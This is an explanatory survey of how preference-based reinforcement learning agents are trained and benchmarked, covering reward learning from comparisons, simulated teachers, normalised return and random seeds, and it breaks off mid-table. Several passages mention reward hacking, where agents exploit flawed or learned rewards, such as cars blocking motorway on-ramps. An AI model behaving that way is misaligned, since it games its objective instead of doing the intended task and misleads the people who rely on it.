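# Evaluating Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Fairly: Environments, Random Seeds and Baselines Trained on the True Reward

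## How preference-trained agents are built and tested

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of methods for training an agent from judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Ordinarily someone must write the program's goal as a numerical score, but PbRL relies instead on comparisons made by a human or simulated teacher. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea to deep neural networks, and much of the later work builds on their design.

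An agent is a program that receives the state of its environment at each time step (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and chooses an action (the force to apply at each joint). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a reward, a single number, after every action. The return is the sum of those rewards over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. A simulated walker that receives a reward of 0.8 per step over 1,000 steps has a return of 800. Training algorithms often maximise a discounted version of this sum, in which later rewards count for less.

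Writing a good reward is hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes how engineers in practice adjust the reward by trial and error until the agent behaves acceptably. PbRL replaces that work with comparisons.

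### The training loop

Training starts with an untrained policy and an untrained model of the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides what follows into four phases, which repeat until training ends:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program stores the resulting behaviour without any reward attached.
2. The program takes two segments (short runs of states and actions) from the store and obtains a label from the teacher.
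3. The program fits a reward function, the learned reward, to all the labels collected so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the learned reward where the environment's reward would normally go.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes side by side, so that the policy kept training while labels came in.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) distinguishes comparisons between single actions, between states and between whole trajectories. Comparing single actions by their long-term effects is demanding because the teacher has to know how each choice would turn out. Whole trajectories are easy to judge, but the judgment doesn't show which moments led to it. Segments are a compromise between the two. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their paid labellers took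 three to five seconds to compare an average pair. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, while very short ones wasted effort because people needed time to understand the situation.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) labels a pair of segments (1, 0) if the teacher prefers the first, (0, 1) if the teacher prefers the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It discards pairs that the teacher finds incomparable. Because labelling takes human time, studies fix a feedback budget, the number of labels that an agent may use, and many methods try to select informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked for labels on the pairs where the models' predictions differed most, but in some of their tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

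### From labels to a reward

A label gives only an order, while the policy needs a number at every step. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for its sum over a segment $\sigma$. The model sets the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 at

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

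If the learned rewards sum to 6 over the first segment and 5 over the second, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is $e^6/(e^6+e^5) = 1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points also corresponds to a probability of winning.

Fitting the reward means choosing $\hat r$ so that these probabilities agree with the labels. The standard measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, added up over all labelled pairs, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two numbers in the label:

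$$L = -\sum \left[\, y_1 \ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + y_2 \ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

In the example, if the label favors the first segment, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If it favors the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and the training step then lowers the predicted reward for the states and actions in the first segment and raises it for those in the second. A single label doesn't identify which step in the segment mattered. The model can learn this only from many overlapping comparisons, if at all.

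People also make careless mistakes, but under the plain formula an error is almost impossible when the gap in reward is large enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to about 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95.

Only the difference between the two sums enters the formula. Segments with sums of 106 and 105 also give 0.73, and if all segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes none of the predictions. The labels therefore do not determine the zero point of the learned reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled its output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Agents trained on different learned rewards collect returns in different units, and an agent may get a high return under its own learned reward only because its policy has found an error in the reward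 model. Comparing agents therefore requires a measure from outside the training loop.

The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward keeps changing as new labels arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, partly because these cope better with a changing reward. PEBBLE, a later method that Lee and colleagues describe, reuses old experience, so it needs to collect less. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored past steps, and recalculates the rewards for all stored steps each time the reward model changes. PEBBLE begins with a label-free phase in which the agent practises reaching varied states, because an untrained policy produces little that a teacher could usefully compare.

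### Online and offline training

The loop above is online, meaning that the agent gathers new experience while it learns, and the teacher judges behaviour that the agent has only just learned to produce. In offline training the experience is fixed in advance. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, start from a stored dataset of trajectories, choose pairs of segments from it for labelling, fit a reward, score every step in the dataset with that reward, and train a policy on the result. The agent does not act in the environment until the final evaluation. This is safer and cheaper, since a physical robot need not try out bad behaviour. The policy can learn only from what the dataset covers, but it may join pieces of it in new ways. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to circle a maze from data that contained no complete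 circuit.

Researchers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. Kharyal and colleagues call their feedback "offline" because the set of labels is fixed, even though the agent then trains by acting in the environment. Abdelkareem and colleagues class PEBBLE as offline because it learns from stored experience, but PEBBLE keeps adding to that experience, so it is online in the sense used here. The distinction matters in practice. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies, because the early labels had captured only part of the true reward.

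### Testing on tasks with a hidden reward

Researchers usually test PbRL, which is designed for tasks without a reward function, on benchmarks that have one. They hide the true reward from the agent, train it on preferences, and then use the true reward to score its behaviour.

Researchers test on tasks with a known reward so that they can measure how well each agent performs. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. No reward for a backflip existed, so they could only watch the result and publish a video. A video can show that a method works, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether one method needs fewer labels than another. With a known reward, researchers can score each trained agent by its true return. They can also use the reward to generate the labels. A simulated teacher is a program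 that adds up the true reward over each segment and labels the pair accordingly. If it always picks the segment with the higher sum, it is an oracle teacher. Christiano and colleagues' experiments with human labellers each took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, whereas a simulated teacher labels pairs immediately and can do so for hundreds of runs.

Simulated teachers can also be designed to make mistakes. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) sample their main set of labels from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true reward, so the teacher sometimes prefers the worse segment, most often when the two have similar true rewards. This is more realistic than an oracle, but it still favours the method because the reward model assumes the same formula.

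Human labels change the results more on some tasks than on others. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for the same method trained on labels from a scripted teacher and on labels from people, with five runs per dataset. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of that gap came from the simulated two-legged walker, whose score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one dataset, while a hopping robot scored slightly higher with human labels.

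Hiding the reward from an agent also requires removing other cues about it. In many benchmarks an episode ends as soon as the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from the ending that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the preference labels.

### The agents in a test, and what a seed controls

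A true return of 800 means little by itself, so researchers compare the preference-trained agent with other agents that differ from it mainly in the reward they train on.

Preference-trained agents are most often tested alongside a reference agent, which learns the same task by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well as an agent with full access to the reward, using much scarcer feedback. Zhou and Biyik make the same comparison offline, training every policy with the same algorithm on the same dataset and changing only the reward attached to the data.

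Fewer studies include an agent trained on a null reward, which carries no information about the task. Shin and colleagues used two versions, zero at every step and the dataset's average reward at every step. Unlike a random policy, which has learned nothing, a null-reward agent is fully trained and learns what it can from the data and the algorithm. On many of the datasets that Shin and colleagues examined, this was enough to match the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent scores 900 and the preference-trained agent 810. If the null-reward agent scores 200, the labels account for most of the preference-trained agent's score, but if it scores 800, they may have contributed almost nothing. Comparing the preference-trained agent only with the reference agent would not distinguish these cases.

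Each of these scores also depends on chance. A run is one complete, independent training, and its seed is the number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes the run's random choices. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) lists what the seed controls in its experiments, including the initial weights of the networks, the order of the training examples, the sampling of preferences and the randomness of the final evaluation. Every seed uses the same fixed datasets, so the spread between offline runs does not include chance differences in how the data were produced. In online training, the seed also affects exploration. A chance difference in early behaviour changes which segments the teacher sees, which changes the learned reward and then the policy, so the runs become increasingly different.

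The variation a study measures therefore depends on which parts of the process it repeats. Kharyal and colleagues, whose method learns from ratings of single trajectories instead of comparisons, repeated both the reward learning and the policy training for each of five seeds. If they had fitted one reward and retrained only the policy, they would have missed the variation in the learned reward. Extra test episodes do not count as extra runs. Zhou and Biyik evaluated each policy on five episodes at a time, but their five seeds gave them only five independent policies. Changing the seed also does not capture variation in human labels, since a person may label the same pair differently on another day.

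Researchers disagree about which measurements make a test fair. The most widely used test compares an agent's true return with that of a reference agent, an approach that Lee and colleagues turned into a standard benchmark. Other researchers would test the learned reward. Zhou and Biyik check how well it predicts labels for pairs it has not seen, and Kharyal and colleagues compare how the learned and true rewards rank the same trajectories. A third group holds that only human labels and human judgement can show whether a method achieves its purpose. Kharyal and colleagues support this view with a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their own authors.

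## The case for scoring true return against a reference agent

The argument for the standard test starts from Christiano and colleagues' definition, under which a reward function generates a teacher's preferences if the teacher always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. An agent that has learned such preferences well should collect a high return under the reward that generated them. If that reward is the benchmark's own, the true return measures everything the designer wants within the test.

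Dividing the preference-trained agent's true return by the reference agent's measures how close it came to the return the designer could have got by writing the reward down. A program can supply the preference labels, so another laboratory can repeat the procedure exactly, and researchers can rerun it each time they change a detail of their method.

### Robots and video games with the reward hidden

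Christiano and colleagues ran the test on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. The robot tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and their rewards were simple formulas of distances, positions and speeds. On these tasks, the agents learned with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For each task, one agent received 700 labels from a person, other agents received 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from an oracle teacher, and a reference agent trained on the true reward. The published curves average five runs, except the human-labelled agent's, which shows a single run. Contractors supplied most of the human labels after reading a task description of one or two sentences, but one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks because time was short.

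With 700 labels, the preference-trained agents nearly matched the reference agent's average return on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and varied more. With 1,400 oracle labels, they did slightly better than the reference agent. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, meaning that it gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to high reward. An agent can learn more easily from such a reward than from one that arrives only with success.

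Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's. The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where the agent trained on human labels clearly beat those trained on the oracle's. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

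The Atari games were harder. The agents learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), another algorithm that uses only fresh experience, and human teachers gave 5,500 labels per game. The curves average three runs, except those for human labels, which again show a single run. (The paper also lists oracle budgets of 350, 700 and 1,400 for the games, but its results refer to 3,300 labels and its follow-up experiments to 5,500, so the smaller figures appear to have been carried over from the robot tasks.) On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 oracle labels matched or nearly matched the reference agent. On Seaquest and Qbert, the oracle-labelled agents learned more slowly but ended near its level. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they never reached its level, but they improved substantially and often cleared the first level of SpaceInvaders.

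On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Qbert and Enduro were exceptions. In Qbert, the human-labelled agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a driving game, the human-labelled agent beat the reference agent. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the reference agent seldom received the reward for overtaking, while the human teachers tended to favour any progress towards it. The Ant and Enduro results each come from one human-labelled run, so they show that human labels can do better, but not how often. They also raise the question of whether the reference agent is an upper limit, which a later section discusses.

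The method's practical advantage is clearest in the experiments that changed parts of the system. Christiano and colleagues tested six modifications, including using one reward model instead of several, comparing single moments instead of segments, and fitting the reward to each segment's true total instead of to comparisons. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from totals on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies widely, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. They ran each variant five times on each robot task with 700 simulated labels per run, or 21,000 labels per task for all six variants. At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per label, people would have needed between 17 and 29 hours to label one task. The researchers estimated that 5,000 human labels cost about $36 at the United States minimum wage, compared with about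 $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

### A teacher with adjustable faults

A simulated teacher that never errs makes the test easy to run but is a poor imitation of people. Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to keep the speed of simulated labels while allowing the teacher to make mistakes. They also wanted a common set of tasks and measures, because without one nobody could compare results between papers.

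The benchmark's labelling program, SimTeacher, receives two segments and has five settings: a rationality constant $\beta$, a discount factor $\gamma$, an error probability $\epsilon$, and two thresholds, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ and $\delta_{\text{equal}}$. It works through the following steps:

1. It adds up the true reward over each segment. If even the larger total is below $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair, as a person might who saw nothing worth preferring in either clip.
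2. If the two totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it returns a tie, (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, with a probability that depends on the two segments' rewards.
4. With probability $\epsilon$ it reverses the preference it has drawn, to imitate a slip.

The probability in the third step is a Bradley-Terry formula with two additions. For a segment of $H$ steps, write $G$ for the total in which later steps count more:

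$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta G(\sigma^1)} + e^{\beta G(\sigma^2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight, which imitates a teacher who mostly remembers the end of the segment. The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. If the totals are 6 and 5, the teacher picks the first with probability 0.5 at $\beta = 0$, 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 5$, and the choice becomes certain as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

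These settings define six teachers. Each of the other five differs from the oracle in one respect, so a drop in performance has one possible cause.

| Teacher | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ | Thresholds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | both 0 | always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | both 0 | errs more often when totals are close |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | both 0 | reverses one label in ten |
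| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | declares close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | both 0 | gives most weight to the end of the segment |

The supplement lists an error probability of 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the oracle, so the 0.1 in the main text must be the intended value.

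A fixed threshold would mean different things on tasks with different rewards, and also early and late in training, so the Skip and Equal teachers use a moving one:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

$T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, segments last 50, and the policy currently averages 800. An average segment then earns 40 and the threshold is 4. The Equal teacher calls totals of 42 and 39 a tie, and the Skip teacher discards a pair only if both totals are below 4. Lee and colleagues made no such adjustment for the Stoc teacher, whose reliability also depends on the size of the rewards. It would choose correctly between 42 and 39 about 95% of the time, but multiplying every reward by ten would make it almost always correct on the same pair.

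### Four tasks, two methods and one ratio

B-Pref has two locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Walker-walk (two legs) and Quadruped-walk (four legs), and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, Button Press and Sweep Into. In all four, the agent reads the robot's state directly instead of through a camera, and the reward is dense, meaning it guides the agent throughout the task and not only on completion. Lee and colleagues chose these conditions to keep the difficulties of vision and exploration out of the comparison.

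B-Pref tested two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is a new version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses the more recent proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC). The procedure in *PEBBLE* (2021) begins with a label-free practice phase, in which the agent earns a substitute reward for reaching a state far from its nearest neighbours among the states it has already visited. This keeps the agent moving into unfamiliar territory. In B-Pref this phase lasts 10,000 steps for PEBBLE and 32,000 for PrefPPO, and the reference agents practise too.

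The score is a fraction:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the preference-trained agent}}{\text{average true return of the agent trained on the true reward}}$$

A preference-trained agent with a return of 720 scores 0.8 against a reference agent with a return of 900. On the two robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task, instead of the return. They assessed feedback efficiency by changing the maximum number of labels, and robustness by changing the teacher.

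B-Pref trains two agents on the true reward, one with SAC and one with PPO, and its supplement plots both next to the preference-trained agents. Neither the main text nor the supplement states which agent's return goes in the formula's denominator for each method. The ratio's stated purpose is to make different learning algorithms comparable, which suggests that PEBBLE's return is divided by the SAC agent's and PrefPPO's by the PPO agent's.

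The choice of reference agent could change a ranking. Suppose that SAC reaches a return of 900 on the true reward and PPO 500, while PEBBLE reaches 720 and PrefPPO 450. Dividing PEBBLE's return by SAC's and PrefPPO's by PPO's measures how much each method loses by giving up the true reward. PEBBLE scores 0.80 and PrefPPO 0.90, so PrefPPO loses less. Dividing both returns by SAC's compares the agents' performance directly. The scores are then 0.80 and 0.50, and PEBBLE is clearly the better agent. Both comparisons are useful.

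Lee and colleagues summarise the ten runs in each condition by their interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores, so that one failed or lucky run cannot move the result far. They estimate 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the ten runs and measuring how much the IQM changes.

By this measure, PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most environments once training had levelled off, with large leads on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, none of which ever prefers the worse segment. Both often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Earlier tests that used only an oracle could not have revealed this weakness.

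A less expected finding was that the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the oracle on Quadruped-walk. Equal plausibly helped because an oracle has to pick a winner even when two segments are almost the same. The resulting label looks just like one for an obvious difference, so the reward model tries to separate segments that hardly differ. Equal labels such pairs as ties, which is more accurate. The explanation for Skip is less clear, partly because the researchers say in their results that this teacher discards pairs with similar behaviour, whereas their algorithm discards pairs in which both segments are poor.

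Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare design choices. On Quadruped-walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels, PEBBLE learned best when it queried pairs on which its reward models were uncertain. Choosing pairs for variety did no better than choosing at random, and took longer. The Equal teacher declared more ties on the uncertain pairs than on other pairs, but agents still did better with them. Requesting more of the labels early or late in training made little difference in most environments. Softening the labels (training towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0) gave at most a marginal gain with the Mistake teacher, in a trial on Walker-walk with 500 labels and five runs. Every designer of such a system has to make these choices, and comparing the options required many complete training runs under identical conditions.

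### Reading a score across feedback budgets

A single normalised return depends heavily on how many labels the agent had. Computing it at several label budgets is more informative because it shows how many labels an improvement saves. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) applied B-Pref's procedure in this way to their method, REED ("rewards encoding environment dynamics").

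In PEBBLE the reward model learns only from labelled segments. REED also trains it, without labels, to predict an encoding of the next state from a state and an action, using every step the agent has stored. The model then learns the reward from the labels on top of that encoding, so it already represents what actions lead to before it learns which outcomes the teacher prefers. The distillation version of REED trains the model to bring its prediction close to the encoding of the actual next state, while the contrastive version trains it to pick out the actual next state from a batch of candidates.

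The researchers kept Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk and the two robot-arm tasks and added Cheetah-run, in which a two-legged robot runs. These are their average scores over ten runs with an oracle teacher:

| Task | Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
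| | REED, contrastive | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Cheetah-run | PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The study's summary names all three tasks, then reports that REED recovers 83% and 66% of true-reward performance, against 38% and 21% without it. These figures cover only two of the tasks, both with 50 oracle labels. An earlier workshop version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), makes clear that the 83% and 38% are for Quadruped-walk and the 66% and 21% are for Walker-walk. The 83% also comes from the contrastive version of REED, and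 the 66% from the distillation version. A user who had to choose one version in advance would have got 83% and 62% with the contrastive version, or 65% and 66% with the distillation version.

The 83% figure is also reported inconsistently. The main table of the 2024 paper lists 0.31 for contrastive REED in this condition and 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net, a rival method. The paper's appendix and the 2022 version both list 0.83 for contrastive REED, with the same standard deviation of 0.12, so the main table probably has the two entries swapped. If so, the averages at the foot of that table are also wrong. They are printed as 0.64 for contrastive REED and 0.57 for Meta-Reward-Net, but would be 0.69 and 0.52 with the entries exchanged.

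Metcalf and colleagues also claim that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. Compared with PEBBLE, this holds on one of the three tasks. On Quadruped-walk, the contrastive version of REED scores 0.83, close to the 0.86 that PEBBLE reached with 1,000 labels, which is a nearly twentyfold reduction. Even the distillation version's 0.65 is above PEBBLE's score at 500. On Walker-walk, the better version's 0.66 falls between PEBBLE's scores at 200 and 500 labels. On Cheetah-run, the better version's 0.70 is about what PEBBLE reached with 200, a fourfold reduction. These reductions are still large, but the contrastive version's score on Quadruped-walk fell from 0.83 to 0.67 when the agent received twice as many labels, so the 0.83 is a weak basis for a precise claim.

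The study's ratio also differs from B-Pref's, although both go by the name of normalised return. B-Pref compares agents after training has levelled off. Metcalf and colleagues compute the ratio throughout training and average it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{true reward of the preference-trained agent at point } t}{\text{true reward of the reference agent at point } t}$$

In this formula $T$ is the number of training steps or episodes. An agent whose ratio at five points in training is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 scores 0.64 by this formula and 1.0 by B-Pref's. An agent "recovering 66%" on Walker-walk may therefore have ended much closer to the reference agent's performance than 66%, but taken longer to get there. The averaged ratio is a reasonable measure when speed of learning matters, but it is not comparable with a B-Pref score.

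In the same tables, at 50 labels, contrastive REED improved PEBBLE's scores on the two walking tasks less with the Mistake teacher than with the oracle. This contradicts Metcalf and colleagues' claim that REED helps especially when some of the labels are wrong. On Quadruped-walk, it raised the score from 0.38 to 0.83 with the oracle, but only from 0.40 to 0.49 with the Mistake teacher. On Walker-walk, it raised the score from 0.21 to 0.62 with the oracle and from 0.22 to 0.44 with the Mistake teacher.

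REED needs a reward network that processes the state and the action separately before combining them. The researchers also report that this change of network does not explain REED's gains, but on the robot-arm tasks it may explain a good part of them. With 2,500 oracle labels on Button Press, PEBBLE scored 0.37, PEBBLE with only the new network 0.58, and full contrastive REED 0.49. On Sweep Into, the three scores were 0.15, 0.33 and 0.21. With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, however, the full method scored 0.47 and the new network alone 0.41.

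REED still outperforms PEBBLE on the locomotion tasks. The standard test scores every combination of task, teacher, budget and method on one scale, so readers can check a paper's conclusions against its own tables, which they could not do with a set of videos. Users of the test seldom mention this advantage.

### The limits that B-Pref's designers state

Lee and colleagues name the transfer of learned rewards as one thing B-Pref leaves out. The benchmark scores an agent in the environment where it learned its reward, and does not test whether that reward would still work if the robot's physics or starting position changed.

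They also leave camera images and sparse rewards to later work. Using only direct readings of the robot's state makes the problem much easier, as Metcalf and colleagues found when they trained agents from images. With 500 oracle labels on Walker-walk, PEBBLE scored 0.74 from state readings and 0.11 from images. REED narrowed the gap, and its better version scored 0.58 from images. On Cheetah-run, PEBBLE's score from images stayed at or below 0.03 even with 1,000 labels.

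Lee and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their simulated teachers. They write that real human input would be ideal, but that they gave it up because it is too slow and because nobody can score the agent against a person's reward function without access to it. They accept that perhaps none of their teachers alone errs the way people do. SimTeacher could combine faults, for example in a teacher that gives most weight to the end of a clip, declares ties and reverses one label in ten, but the published experiments change only one setting at a time.

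## Environments, feedback budgets and seed counts in published studies

Researchers take most PbRL tasks from five public suites of simulated environments. The suites differ in what the true reward measures, whether an episode can end early, and how studies report the result.

| Suite | The agent's task | The true reward | Early ending | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | play a video game from the screen | points scored | when the game is over | game score |
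| Gym MuJoCo | move a simulated robot, usually forwards | speed minus a charge for effort, often with a bonus for staying upright | when a hopper, walker or ant falls; never for the cheetah | return |
| DeepMind Control Suite | make a robot stand, walk or run | 0 to 1 per step for the right posture and speed | none in the walking and running tasks | return, at most 1,000 |
| Meta-World | use a robot arm to open a drawer, press a button or hammer a nail | progress towards the goal, from reaching the object to moving it | none | success rate |
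| D4RL locomotion | move Gym's hopper, walker or cheetah | as in Gym | as in Gym | normalised score |
| D4RL mazes | steer a ball or a four-legged robot to a goal | usually 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere | at the goal for the four-legged robot; none for the ball | normalised score |
| D4RL kitchen | do four chores with a robot arm, such as opening a microwave | 1 for each finished chore | after the fourth chore | share of chores finished |

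Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screen because it would have revealed the hidden reward.

D4RL is a collection of stored datasets for offline training. Its locomotion datasets differ in the agents that produced them. "Medium-replay" data contains everything an agent experienced while it trained up to a middling level, and "medium-expert" data mixes the behaviour of a middling agent with that of an expert. The suite's score puts a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100:

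$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

If a random policy returns 20 and the expert returns 3,220, an agent that returns 1,620 scores 50. The formula resembles normalised return, but it uses a fixed expert return that comes with the suite, whereas normalised return uses a reference agent that the researchers train themselves.

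Some studies leave out parts of these suites or go beyond them. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, used D4RL's locomotion and kitchen data but left out AntMaze, the four-legged robot maze task, because other researchers had reported a critical bug in it. They also tested on Adroit, a simulated hand, but moved the results to a supplement because scores varied widely between runs and hardly at all between methods. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new offline datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite because agents can do well on D4RL even with a wrong reward (discussed in a later section). Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose environments in which a plausible hand-written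 reward leads to unwanted behaviour. In one, cars that maximise average speed end up blocking the on-ramps of a motorway.

### Nine studies side by side

The table in this section compares nine studies from 2017 to 2026, which are only a sample of the published work. Most of them train robots online. The last section discussed the three studies by Christiano, Lee and Metcalf and their colleagues. The other six are more recent and try to make PbRL work despite wrong labels or with fewer human labels.

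*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses wrong labels. Its program compares every label with the reward model's prediction and leaves out labels that disagree strongly with it. But if the model gave a label a probability below one in a thousand, the program treats it as wrong, reverses it and keeps it. Rajaram and colleagues address the same problem by splitting up the pairs. They compress all the preferred segments into a single vector and reward new behaviour for resembling it, so one mislabelled segment has little influence.

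The remaining four try to reduce the labelling effort. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the environment alongside the reward model, and the agent uses the environment model to plan towards outcomes that look promising or uncertain. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects human labels on some tasks and transfers them to a new task that nobody labels. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that matches images to text to label most pairs, and sends a share of the uncertain ones to an oracle. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets all its labels from a vision-language model, a large AI model that answers questions about images, and tries to avoid showing it pairs whose two members it cannot tell apart.

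| Study | Environments | Setting | Source of labels | Feedback budget | Runs | Summary and spread | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (robots) | 8 MuJoCo tasks | online | people; oracle | 350–1,400 | 5 (people: 1) | mean, no interval | TRPO |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (games) | 7 Atari games | online | people; oracle | 3,300–5,500 | 3 (people: 1) | mean, no interval | A2C |
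| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | 2 DeepMind Control, 2 Meta-World | online | six simulated teachers | varies by task | 10 | IQM, 95% confidence interval | SAC and PPO |
| Metcalf and colleagues, 2024 | 3 DeepMind Control, 2 Meta-World | online | simulated teachers | from 50 (locomotion); thousands (robot arm) | 10 | mean, standard deviation | yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | 3 DeepMind Control, 3 Meta-World | online | simulated teacher with errors | 500–4,000 (locomotion); 10,000–80,000 (robot arm) | 10 | mean, standard deviation | SAC |
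| Rajaram and colleagues, 2025 | D4RL: 4 locomotion, 2 kitchen, 2 Adroit datasets | offline | people, with some labels reversed | 100–500 | 8 | mean, standard deviation, Wilcoxon test | IQL, an offline algorithm |
| Nabail and colleagues, 2026 | 10 Meta-World | online | simulated teacher | varies by task | 5–15 | IQM, standard error, Wilcoxon test | none |
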